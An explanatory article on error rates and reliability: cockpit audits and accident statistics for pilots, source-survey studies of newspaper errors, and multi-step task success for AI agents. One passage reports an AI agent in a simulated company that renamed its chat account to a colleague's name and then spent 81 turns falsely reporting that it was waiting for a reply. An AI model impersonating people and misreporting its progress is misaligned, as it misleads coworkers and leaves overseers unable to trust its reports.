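# Error rates in high-stakes work: pilots, journalists, pitchers and AI systems

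## What an error rate measures

An error rate is the number of times something went wrong divided by the number of times it could have gone wrong. Airlines and regulators use error rates to track safety from year to year, factories use them to control quality, and developers of AI systems use them to judge whether a model is ready for a job. How low the rate has to be depends on the work. Airline pilots, journalists and professional baseball pitchers all train for years to do work that demands precision, but the share of mistakes that passengers, readers and fans will tolerate differs widely.

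### Errors, failures and opportunities

An error is an action or output that departs from what someone intended or what the task required, whether or not harm follows. *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations*, from the online air safety reference SKYbrary, similarly defines error as anything a crew does or omits that leads to "deviations from organisational or flight crew intentions or expectations". A pilot who forgets a required callout has made an error even if the aircraft lands normally.

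Other definitions add conditions. *Human error classification and probabilities* (Vatn, 2021) quotes the psychologist James Reason, who counts a planned action that misses its goal as an error only if it fails "without the intervention of some unforeseeable event", which excludes bad luck. Hanover College's course notes, *Error*, define an error as anything that breaks a tolerance limit of the system. By that definition, flying a thousand feet off the assigned altitude is an error but flying ten feet off is not, so someone has to set the tolerance before anyone can count errors.

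Counting errors takes judgement even when there is a written standard. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary airline flights and noted every departure he saw from the company's procedures. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reported 899 of these "deviations". It mostly avoided the word "error" because some deviations were the right thing to do. For example, a pilot listening to air traffic control may have good reason to make a callout late.

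A failure is an error that had consequences because nobody caught it in time. Engineers who study dependable systems make a similar distinction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. If an agent sends a badly formed command to a tool, then notices and repairs it, the agent has recovered from an error. Disclosing data without permission is a failure, however good the agent's final answer is.

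An opportunity is one chance to make an error, such as a flight, a factual statement, a pitch or a task. The number of opportunities is the denominator of the error rate. The residual error rate is the share of opportunities that still end in an error after training, practice and checking. If a translator gets 4 sentences in 100 wrong and an editor fixes 3 of them, the residual error rate is 1%.

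### Counting in nines

Success rates close to 100% are hard to compare by eye. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures out of ten, though the rate rises by less than one percentage point. Engineers therefore count nines. 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the error rate tenfold. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so 95% is about 1.3 nines.

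The last column of the table shows the same levels as downtime for a service meant to run all year, such as a website. Those figures come from *Five Nine Problems*, an essay on software and reliability.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million opportunities | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | about 9 hours |
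| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 52 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 | 30 seconds |

### One career, three denominators

A success rate given as a number of nines, such as 99.999%, means nothing until someone defines what counts as an opportunity for error. An airline career, for example, can be measured in flying hours. Captain Cal Flanigan of Delta Air Lines flew more than 26,000 hours in 37 years, according to *By the numbers* in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That total is plausible, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the average for pilots at 75 flying hours a month, and at that pace 26,000 hours take about 29 years.

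Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures for 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight. At that average, 26,000 hours is roughly 11,000 flights, though a pilot who flies mostly long routes will have fewer. Each flight involves many small actions. At one airline that Dismukes and Berman studied, the checklists alone had 197 items, counting challenges and responses, which comes to about 2.2 million items over 11,000 flights.

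Suppose a pilot with a career of this length has exactly one accident. The success rate depends on the unit counted. It is 99.991% (four nines) per flight, 99.996% per hour, and 99.99995% (better than six nines) per checklist item.

The gap between two accident rates can depend on whether accidents are counted per departure or per flight hour. In older US figures from the Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero*, small commuter airlines had 2.3 times the accident rate of large carriers per departure, but about 8 times the rate per flight hour. Together, these rates imply that the average commuter flight lasted a little over half an hour and the average large-carrier flight nearly two hours. Since a short flight has a takeoff and a landing like any other, counting by the hour makes short flights look worse.

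An error rate looks lower per mile than per trip, and it also depends on which events are counted. For 2014, the Flight Safety Foundation gives the large US carriers 0.311 accidents per 100,000 departures, which is five nines, and 0.0037 per million miles, which is eight. In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly also credits ordinary human drivers with eight nines, at about one death per 100 million miles. Kelly counts only deaths, while the airline figure includes every accident, and none of the airline accidents that year was fatal. The matching eight nines therefore do not mean that driving was as safe as flying.

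The right denominator for an error rate is usually the one that tracks the actual chances to go wrong. The crews that Berman watched made an average of 15 deviations per flight. The flights lasted 2.0 hours on average, which gives 7.5 deviations per hour, but the hourly figure is misleading because longer flights did not have more deviations. Most deviations came in busy phases such as the climb and the descent, and few came in the long cruise between them, so a per-hour rate would make a crew look better simply for flying further.

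Counting errors per opportunity is better, but someone still has to decide what counts as one opportunity. Crews made 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, a rate of 1.6% across 197 items. But a pilot can get a single item wrong in several ways, such as not answering, using the wrong words or answering without looking. Dismukes and Berman count each of these as a separate opportunity, and on that basis judge the rate to be "probably well under one percent".

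### Expected failures

Judging whether an error rate is good enough depends mostly on two rules of arithmetic. The simpler rule is that the expected number of failures equals the failure rate times the number of opportunities for failure. The airlines' trade association counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million (IATA, 2026). If every flight carried that average risk, a pilot would have 0.0145 expected accidents over a career of 11,000 flights, so about one such career in seventy would include an accident.

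The rule also explains why a tiny error rate can still be too high for a busy system. *Five Nine Problems* describes code its author wrote that failed only when a check value computed from the input was zero, which happens one time in 65,536. The code was correct 99.998% of the time. Reviewers and limited testing with random inputs missed the flaw, but the code failed within an hour of entering service.

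The expected number of failures is an average. The actual number can be higher or lower, so a record with no failures can be due to luck. If each of a million independent opportunities has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none.

### Many successes in a row

The other rule applies to work in which every step has to go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. At 95% per step, two steps both succeed 90% of the time, ten steps 60% and twenty steps 36%.

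*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops to some level s. The number of steps is the logarithm of s divided by the logarithm of p, the chance of getting each step right. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a worker who is right 95% of the time can manage about 14 steps, one at 99% about 69, and one at 99.9% about 693. In this range, each added nine makes the feasible task roughly ten times longer, so an improvement that looks trivial on a single step can matter a great deal over a long job.

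As Sinha and colleagues explain, the formula assumes that errors are independent, that the success rate is the same at every step, and that nobody goes back to fix mistakes. Independence means that an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more or less likely. Real work can violate any of these assumptions, which can make the formula's estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The assumption of a constant success rate per turn was too hopeful in Sinha and colleagues' own experiment. They gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written-out reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, because the success rate per turn fell as the task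 went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models did even worse on later ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

A test of longer and more practical jobs had the opposite result. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents chains of up to 20 linked subtasks to carry out through the interfaces that business software uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when each was given separately. From that rate, the formula predicts that it would finish about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it finished 72.7%.

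Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which checked the end of each chain and the earlier steps that the end depended on, but not every subtask. Efficient runs needed fewer than 20 calls to the software, so 20 probably overstates the number of chances to fail. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap arises because errors cluster, since an agent that copes with the early parts of a job tends to cope with the later parts too. They did not measure how much each explanation contributes.

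The share of jobs completed without error can depend heavily on how errors cluster. A 20-step job with a 5% error rate per step has one expected error, whether or not errors are independent. If one job in twenty is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, 95% of jobs are error-free. If every job has exactly one error, none are. If errors are independent, about 36% of jobs are error-free.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a single early decision spoiled nearly everything after it. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those turns should not be counted as 81 independent errors. The formula p^n assumes independence, so it is best used as a baseline when nothing is known about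 how errors are related, and corrected once something is.

### Five percent in three jobs

Suppose that an airline pilot, a journalist and a baseball pitcher each fail at 5% of their opportunities.

For a pilot, the error rate could be the share of landings that end in an accident. At IATA's figure of 38.7 million flights a year, a 5% rate would mean 1.9 million accidents, or about 5,300 a day. The actual total for 2025 was 51, counting accidents of every kind. At the 5% rate, a pilot who flew the average 75 hours a month and alternated landings with a colleague would have an accident every five or six weeks.

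The 5% is a rate of failures, which matters because a 5% rate of errors would be unremarkable. On 11 of the 60 flights Berman watched, the aircraft came in outside the limits for a stable approach, and each time the crew either brought it back within limits before landing or broke off the approach.

For a journalist, each factual statement is an opportunity for error, and a failure is a false statement that gets past the reporter and the editors into print. At a 5% error rate, an article with 40 such statements, a number chosen for illustration, would contain two false ones on average. If the errors were independent, only 13% of articles would be free of them. A reporter who wrote 150 articles a year would publish 300 false statements and would soon lose the job. Even if the errors killed nobody, readers could not rely on any particular sentence.

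Whether an error rate seems high or low depends on its denominator. On the same assumptions, a reporter with a mistake in 5% of *articles* would get only about one statement in 780 wrong.

For a pitcher, each pitch is an opportunity for error, and a pitch fails if it misses the spot the pitcher aimed at. Out of 100 pitches, a full day's work for a starting pitcher, 5 would miss, which is an excellent day. At that rate, the chance of hitting the target 100 times in a row would be only 0.6%. No coach would ask for that, because under the rules of baseball most misses do little harm. A pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at is called a ball, and the batter walks to first base only if four balls come before three strikes. Even if the umpire called every miss a ball and every other pitch a strike, a batter who never swung would walk about once in 11,600 plate appearances.

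## Pilots: frequent errors, very rare accidents

Airline crews make about three errors on an average flight, yet fewer than one flight in five million ends in a fatal accident. Many of the errors would do no harm even if nobody noticed them. Pilots and controllers, helped by warning systems, usually have several chances to correct the others before they cause damage.

### Watching ordinary flights

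The best counts of cockpit errors come from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit on scheduled flights. Researchers at the University of Texas began developing the method with Delta Air Lines in 1994 to find out whether pilots applied their training in everyday flying. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* that they started from the premise that crews make errors every day and that what matters is how crews manage them.

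Pilots who fear punishment will follow procedures strictly while an observer watches. The airline and the pilots' association therefore sign an agreement that keeps the data confidential and anonymous. Merritt and Klinect (2006) describe the rest of the procedure in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*. Observers train for five days and make at least two practice observations. For each error, they record who made it, whether anyone noticed, how the crew responded and what happened as a result. Analysts then check the coding against the observer's written account, and the airline's experts check it against the company's manuals.

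Merritt and Klinect pooled observations of 4,532 flights at 25 airlines from 2002 to 2006. The observers recorded 13,675 errors, or 3.0 per flight, and about 80% of flights had at least one. Berman, who noted every departure from procedure, counted five times as many errors per flight, so the total probably depends a good deal on how closely observers look.

Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of the errors. But only about 25% of all errors had a consequence that the observers could see. 6% led to a further error, and 19% put the aircraft in what the auditors call an undesired state, such as flying too fast, drifting off course or heading for the wrong runway. So at least 20% of errors had no visible consequence even though crews did not respond to them. Still, a third of all flights had at least one undesired state.

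Some kinds of error are much more likely to have consequences than others. Procedural errors, such as a skipped callout, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of those with consequences. Errors in handling the aircraft or its automation made up a third of all errors but three quarters of those with consequences.

An airline with a low error count may still manage its errors poorly. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) compared audits at three airlines. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

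| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per flight | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Errors with consequences per 100 flights | 15 | 48 | 18 |

Crews at Airline C made almost three times as many errors as crews at Airline A, but only slightly more errors that mattered. Helmreich and colleagues also found large differences between fleets within one airline, and warned against treating their figures as industry norms. The later average of three errors per flight comes from many more airlines, but individual airlines and fleets vary around it too.

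Some errors are deliberate shortcuts. In audit data published by the Flight Safety Foundation, flights with no deliberate rule-breaking averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, while flights with one deliberate breach averaged 3.9. Crews on both kinds of flight faced about the same number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather, so harder flights don't explain the gap. Breaking a rule may lead to further errors, or careless crews may both break more rules and make more errors.

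### How rare accidents are

IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal. From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted 85 accidents in the same year, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap between ICAO's figures and IATA's. IATA leaves out non-fatal events unless the aircraft suffered major structural damage above a set repair cost. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, while IATA includes some other commercial operations, such as repositioning flights.

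Dividing the audits' three errors per flight by IATA's 1.32 accidents per million flights gives about one accident for every 2.3 million errors. There is about one accident for every 430,000 undesired states. These figures are rough because the audits are about twenty years older than the accident data. Crew error does not cause every accident, so the share of crew errors that end in an accident is even smaller.

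### How a wrong altitude gets corrected

Setting the wrong altitude is a typical handling error. Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend to 8,000 feet. The pilot working the radio repeats the instruction in a "readback". If that pilot misheard and says 6,000, the controller can correct the mistake at once.

Now suppose the readback is right, but the other pilot dials 6,000 into the autopilot. The controller has heard nothing wrong, so the next defence is the cross-check, in which the second pilot confirms the selected number. This usually catches the error within seconds, but Merritt and Klinect list missed cross-checks among the most common procedural errors. On about 7% of flights, an incorrect automation setting reduced safety margins. Their example is a wrong altitude that remained after the cross-check.

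Once the aircraft descends through 8,000 feet, the error becomes an undesired state. The ordinary altitude alert does not help, because it compares the aircraft's height with the selected altitude, which is wrong. But either pilot may remember the clearance, and the controller may notice on radar that the aircraft is too low. If another aircraft is close, a collision avoidance system warns the crew. It uses the positions of nearby aircraft, so the wrong setting does not affect it.

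Merritt and Klinect advise pilots recovering from an error to restore the safety margin first and look for the cause later. In their example, a crew means to land on runway 26L but programs an approach to 26R, and the cross-check misses it. It is better to disconnect the autopilot and fly to the right runway by hand than to work out what is wrong with the computer's settings while the aircraft flies towards the wrong one. With the wrong altitude, the crew would likewise stop the descent and climb back to 8,000 feet before sorting out the dial.

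The wrong altitude leads to a collision only if all of these defences fail while another aircraft is in the way.

### Landing when the rules say go around

Crews do not always use the defences they have. An approach is unstable if, when the aircraft passes a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, it is outside set limits on measures such as speed, rate of descent and alignment with the runway. Airline rules then require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and tries again.

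Crews rarely go around after an unstable approach. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in 95% to 97% of those cases. The cockpit audits gave nearly the same result: 5% of flights had unstable approaches, and 95% of those landed anyway. The two sources are not fully independent, because Blajev and Curtis drew partly on Klinect's work.

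The true share of approaches that break the rules may be higher. Airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their flight-data systems report an approach only if it exceeds more than one limit, whereas most companies require a go-around if it exceeds even one.

Landings after an unstable approach nearly always end well. If 4% of 38.7 million flights have an unstable approach and 97% of those crews land, there are about 1.5 million such landings a year. Even if all 51 accidents in 2025 had followed one of them, the risk would be about one in 29,000. A pilot with a career of 11,000 flights would experience only about 430 of these landings, very probably without an accident. Most pilots therefore learn from experience that they can ignore the rule safely.

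Blajev and Curtis report a survey of 2,340 pilots on why crews land from unstable approaches instead of going around. Pilots who had recently landed from one unstable approach and gone around from another were randomly assigned to describe one of the two, which made the results less likely to reflect differences between cautious and bold pilots. Those describing a landing rated the risk of the instability at 2.4 on a six-point scale, and those describing a go-around rated it at 4.2. Memory may exaggerate the difference, since a safe landing can make the approach seem less risky afterwards.

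The pilots who landed mostly described a normal touchdown. Even so, they tended to agree that they should have decided differently. Their average agreement score was 4.2, compared with 1.4 for those who went around. Only 45% of the pilots who landed said their company reprimanded pilots for flying unstable approaches.

It is less clear whether crews should obey the rule every time. Blajev and Curtis cite a study that found a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. They multiply this 83% by the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing, and conclude that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. But by their own figures, runway excursions are only 33% of accidents, and 83% of that is about 27%. To support the 54% figure, they would need to rely on another analysis they cite, which put the preventable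 share of *all* approach and landing accidents above 80%.

Just over half of the runway excursions followed a stable approach, so they would not have been prevented even if pilots had always obeyed the rule on unstable approaches. Going around is also risky. Pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

Blajev and Curtis recommend changing the limits so they don't require a go-around when the risk is very low, adding automatic alerts, and following up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Better compliance seems possible, since a couple of airlines told them that their crews went around nearly every time an approach was unstable. Airlines can also reduce the number of unstable approaches. According to Merritt and Klinect, Continental Airlines used its 1996 audit to retrain its pilots and work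 on its procedures, and its 2000 audit found 70% fewer unstable approaches.

### A hundred chances to crash

Some writers credit the low accident rate to human reliability. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, roughly estimated that reliability to show how far AI models of the time fell short of it. Before the pandemic, there were about 40 million commercial flights a year and only a handful of fatal crashes. Vance assumed that a pilot has 100 chances to crash the aircraft on each flight, which makes 4 billion chances a year and a failure rate of about one in a billion.

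One in a billion is nine nines. (Vance's essay also gives the rate as a percentage, which has one nine too many.) At the 2021 to 2025 rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, the same method gives one in 560 million, or 8.7 nines. Two of those nines come from assuming 100 chances per flight, and without that assumption the record is 6.7 nines per flight.

Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out, about Vance's similar estimate for driving, that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile, but not 100 life-or-death ones, because they can correct most bad decisions with another decision.

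The cockpit audits support this objection. If a flight really has 100 opportunities for error and crews make three errors, they get 97% right, or about 1.5 nines. At three errors per flight, there are about 17 million errors for each fatal accident, which accounts for the other 7.2 nines. So most of the reliability in Vance's estimate comes from how rarely an error leads to a fatal accident. Some errors are harmless, and people or equipment stop others in time.

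Other readers argued that the whole system deserves the credit. Institutions add safeguards so that safety does not depend on one person, and engineers design vehicles and roads so that mistakes are less likely to cause serious harm. In aviation, for example, manufacturers must show that catastrophic failures of aircraft systems are extremely improbable.

Differences in accident rates fit this view. From 2021 to 2025, airlines based in Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights, about 50 times the rate of 0.18 for airlines based in North Asia. In 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights and non-members had 3.09. These gaps are too large to come from differences in human nature between airlines. They could come from differences in training, aircraft, airports and oversight, though the accident rates alone do not show how much each contributes.

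One reader defended Vance by arguing that the source of the reliability doesn't matter. If people are reliable only because of certain procedures, and AI systems can't use those procedures, people are still the more reliable choice. That is reasonable for deciding who should do a job as it exists today. But another reader noted that such jobs have evolved around the mistakes people tend to make. An AI system that makes different mistakes might do badly in the same job even if it makes fewer, and might do better in a job redesigned around its own weaknesses.

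### When a system is already very safe

People usually make a dangerous activity safer by studying what went wrong, then adding a rule, a device or more training to prevent it. René Amalberti, a physician who studies industrial safety, argued in 2001 that this approach stops working once a system is very safe. A chart in his later talk, *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, ranked activities by their risk of death, with Himalayan mountaineering near the dangerous end and scheduled flights, European railways and nuclear power at the safe end. Past them, a line on the chart read "No system beyond this point".

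*Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) examines Amalberti's concerns using Norwegian railways. One problem is that there are too few accidents to learn from. Between 1962 and 2011, Norway had 23 fatal train accidents, and two of them caused 46 of the 81 deaths. How safe a decade looks therefore depends largely on whether it includes a disaster.

Airlines have the same problem. ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, which ICAO called the year's strongest safety improvement. But if the underlying risk had been the same in both years, a difference at least that large would occur about 18% of the time. IATA's count rose from seven to eight over the same two years.

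Organisations with few accidents can study minor incidents instead, but Elvik and Voll found these hard to interpret. Reports of incidents on Norway's main railway lines rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Hazards may have increased, or staff may have become better at spotting them or just more willing to report them. The number of accidents per reported incident fell sharply until 2007 and then levelled off, but this did not show which explanation was right.

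Another difficulty is that staff who know several barriers stand between a mistake and a collision may come to rely on them and take less care. Elvik and Voll report evidence of this among train drivers who pass signals at danger, for whom the signal is only the first of several defences.

Their data also count against the strongest version of Amalberti's claim. Norway's railway accident rate fell by more than 80% over the fifty years, and the long-term trend for most types of accident was a decline of 3% to 5% a year.

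The airline accident rate fell and then levelled off. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a five-year average of 1.97 accidents per million flights for 2012 to 2016, 1.26 for 2017 to 2021 and 1.27 for 2021 to 2025. Part of this plateau may come from IATA's repair-cost threshold of $1 million, which has not risen with inflation since 2005, so less serious damage now qualifies as an accident.

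The fatal accident rate, which does not depend on repair costs, fell by more than a third over the same decade, from one in 3.5 million flights to one in 5.6 million. At that pace, a tenfold reduction would take about fifty years.

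## Journalists: how many stories contain mistakes

About half of local newspaper stories contain at least one factual mistake, according to the people who appear in them. Newspapers correct very few of these mistakes. Airlines can put an observer in the cockpit to record pilots' errors, but reporters have no such observer, so researchers have mostly relied on the people in the stories to identify mistakes.

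### Asking the people in the story

In 1936, Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis daily papers and mailed them to people named in them, asking what was wrong. Of the 591 stories in the results, 46% had an error. The average was 0.77 errors per story, according to a table of such studies reproduced by Jonathan Stray. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) reports that the most common complaint was that the story got the meaning wrong, followed by wrong names and titles.

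Charnley's method counts only errors that got into print. Nobody knows how many others reporters and editors fixed first. So the 46% is a residual error rate that treats each story as one opportunity for error.

Later researchers copied the method. The largest study is *Accuracy Matters* (2005) by Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the study in those two countries. Both studies separate factual errors, such as a wrong date, from "subjective" ones, where the information is technically correct but misleading.

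| Study | Newspapers | Stories sent out | Response rate | Stories with a factual error | Stories with a subjective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, US | 3 | 1,000 | 59% | 46% (any kind) | |
| Maier, US | 14 | 4,800 | 68% | 48% | 47% |
| Porlezza and colleagues, Switzerland | 5 | 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Porlezza and colleagues, Italy | 5 | 1,000 | 15% | 52% | 56% |

In Maier's study, 61% of stories had at least one factual or subjective error. The most common factual errors were misquotations (21% of stories), wrong headlines (15%), wrong numbers (13%) and misspellings (10%). In Switzerland, misquotations and wrong headlines each affected about 27% of stories. The most common subjective complaint in both countries was that essential information was missing.

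People with a complaint may be more likely to reply. The true share of American stories with a factual error would be 33% if every story without a reply was error-free, and 65% if every one of them had an error. For Italy, the range is 8% to 93%, and Porlezza and colleagues call their Italian results exploratory.

The Swiss papers had the highest error rate, although the researchers had expected Italy to do worst because they considered its journalism less professionalised. One possible reason is that at least two full-time editors traditionally check a story at American papers, while European reporters tend to review each other's work. Another is that Swiss sources are fussier about errors. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), they rated factual errors 2.5 on average, compared with 2.8 in the US, and they trusted their newspapers more. These results fit the second explanation better,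 since less careful papers would be unlikely to earn more trust.

### Whether sources are fair judges

Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, asked reporters whether they agreed with the errors their sources had reported. Sources had reported errors in 47% of 270 stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California. Excluding those in headlines, which reporters don't usually write, there were 200 separate claims of error, and the reporters disputed 78% of them. They accepted 46% of the claims about plain facts, spellings and numbers, but only 5% of those about omissions, emphasis and misquotation.

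Reporters accepted 22% of the claims of error in Tillinghast's study, or about 44 errors in 270 stories. By their own account, then, at most 16% of the stories contained mistakes. Tillinghast's conclusion that even reporters admit to mistakes in two stories out of ten doesn't follow, because 22% is the share of claims, not stories.

Reporters aren't neutral judges of their own mistakes either. Those aged 35 or younger accepted 14% of the claims against them, while older reporters accepted 40%. Younger reporters may have faced weaker complaints, but it seems likelier that they were more defensive.

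Sources can also report too few errors. An earlier study by William Blankenburg found that sources are less critical of reporters they know. They also can't be expected to spot mistakes about things they don't know about.

Comparing stories with official records would avoid the problem, but most facts in a news story have no such record. The best independent evidence comes from Ireland, where researchers fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009 and found errors in 29, or 54%. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Still, the 54% figure is much closer to what sources say than to what the San Jose reporters admitted.

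Longer stories are more likely to contain errors. In San Jose, sources found mistakes in 40% of stories shorter than 10 column inches and in 63% of those longer than 20. Doubling a story's length would by itself produce a similar increase. If 40% of short stories contain an error, 64% of random pairs of them would contain at least one. A newspaper could therefore lower its error rate per story just by printing shorter stories.

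### What newspapers correct

In 2007, Maier presented a study of how often newspapers correct their errors. It covered 3,600 stories from 10 newspapers, and 69% of the sources surveyed replied. They reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. According to Slate, the newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or less than 2%. The highest rate at any one newspaper was 4.2%.

Newspapers can't correct errors they don't know about, and Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about a mistake. Of the rest, some thought the mistake was too small to matter, and others thought a correction would do little good or feared reprisals.

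But complaining barely helped. Sources said they had complained about 130 of the stories, and the papers corrected four of those (3%). They corrected 19 of the other 1,090 (1.7%), and a difference that small could be due to chance.

Maier assumed that the sources were right, so some of the uncorrected errors they reported were probably disagreements. Even if only half of the stories were wrong, the papers corrected less than 4% of them. Yet surveys show that most American editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error. MediaShift (2011) describes journalists reacting to the error rates with disbelief, or objecting that "those aren't real errors".

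The number of corrections a newspaper prints is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's writer attributes the increase to the paper's greater effort to collect complaints, by email and a free phone line, rather than to worse reporting. National Public Radio, a US broadcaster, adopted a stricter corrections policy and then posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. Incident reports on Norway's railways had the same problem.

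Errors also clustered in Maier's study. Sources found an average of just over one factual error per story. If the errors had been independent, about 65% of stories would have had at least one, but only 49% did. This may be because some stories are harder to get right, some reporters are careless or some sources are picky. Mistakes also spread from story to story. Charnley's sources said that many of the errors they marked had already appeared in earlier articles.

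About one error per story is a high rate. At that rate, the reporter in the earlier example, who makes 40 factual statements in each of 150 stories a year, would get about 2.6% of them wrong and publish nearly 160 errors a year. Since this is the average, newspapers clearly don't dismiss reporters for it.

### Misspelt names and invented quotations

Most of the errors in Maier's corrections study were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. The New York Times had corrected 269 misspelt names by early August 2007, and its misspellings included the name of the family that owns the paper. Reporters are not generally expected to lose their jobs over a single error of this kind.

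Inventing a quotation is different from making a mistake. Jonah Lehrer resigned from The New Yorker in 2012 after admitting that he had made up quotations from Bob Dylan, even though they appeared in a book and not in the magazine.

Journalism's rules distinguish between mistakes and deliberate distortion. The US Society of Professional Journalists told its members in its 1996 code to "exercise care to avoid inadvertent error", but said that deliberate distortion "is never permissible". In 1913 the New York World set up a bureau "to correct carelessness and to stamp out fakes and fakers", though the bureau's founders worried much more about the fakes.

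A misquotation and an invented quotation can look identical to a reader, since both attribute words to someone who never said them. But a misheard word is little evidence that anything else in the story is false, whereas a reporter who made up one quotation may have made up others, and editors can't tell which. Inventions are also hard to catch, because often only the person quoted can expose one. Few sources complain, and the reporter may have invented the source too.

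Severity also matters for honest mistakes. American sources rated the severity of misspellings at 1.9 out of 7 and wrong addresses at 3.3, perhaps because a wrong address can send readers to the wrong place. In Switzerland, sources' trust in a story was more closely related to how severe its factual errors were (a correlation of −0.39) than to how many it had (−0.23). In the US, the two correlations were about equal, at −0.46 and −0.45. These correlations may exaggerate the effect of errors, because the same person judged both the errors and the story's credibility, and someone annoyed by a story might rate it harshly on both.

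### Checking a story line by line

Some magazines have a second person verify every fact before publication. Time employed checkers from its first issue in 1923. By the 1940s, they also had to judge whether the facts made sense together.

The checker starts with the draft and the writer's notes, recordings and contacts, then marks everything in the text that could be wrong. A made-up example is "Maria Lopez, 46, who has run the bakery on Elm Street since 2011, said the new tax would cost her $9,000 a year." At least seven things in that sentence could be wrong: the name, the age, the job, the street, the year, whether Lopez said this, and the amount.

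The checker might call Lopez to confirm her name, age and role, and look up the bakery in a business register. The recording shows whether she gave the $9,000 figure. The checker then uses the tax rules to work out whether the figure is right, because an accurately quoted person can still be wrong. The checker ticks off each item only when there is evidence for it, and takes any problems to the writer and editor.

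The main drawback of checking every statement is the time it takes. If each statement took ten minutes to check, a story with 40 statements would take nearly seven hours, and 150 such stories would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. A newspaper would need roughly one checker for every two reporters, and many stories would miss that day's edition.

Maier says that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their own work sentence by sentence, and when reporters and editors are accountable for mistakes. But rereading works better for slips than for misunderstandings, because a reporter who has misunderstood the subject will probably misunderstand it again on the second reading. Sources blamed a reporter's lack of understanding for 26% of the flawed American stories, more than they blamed on deadlines.

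Even professional fact-checkers can miss deliberate fraud because they rely partly on material from the writer. The German magazine Der Spiegel has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, but it published invented reporting by Claas Relotius for years until a colleague exposed him in 2018.

### AI assistants answering questions about the news

AI assistants now do some of the work of journalists by summarising the news. The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in December 2024, and BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

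The BBC then ran a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same four assistants. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

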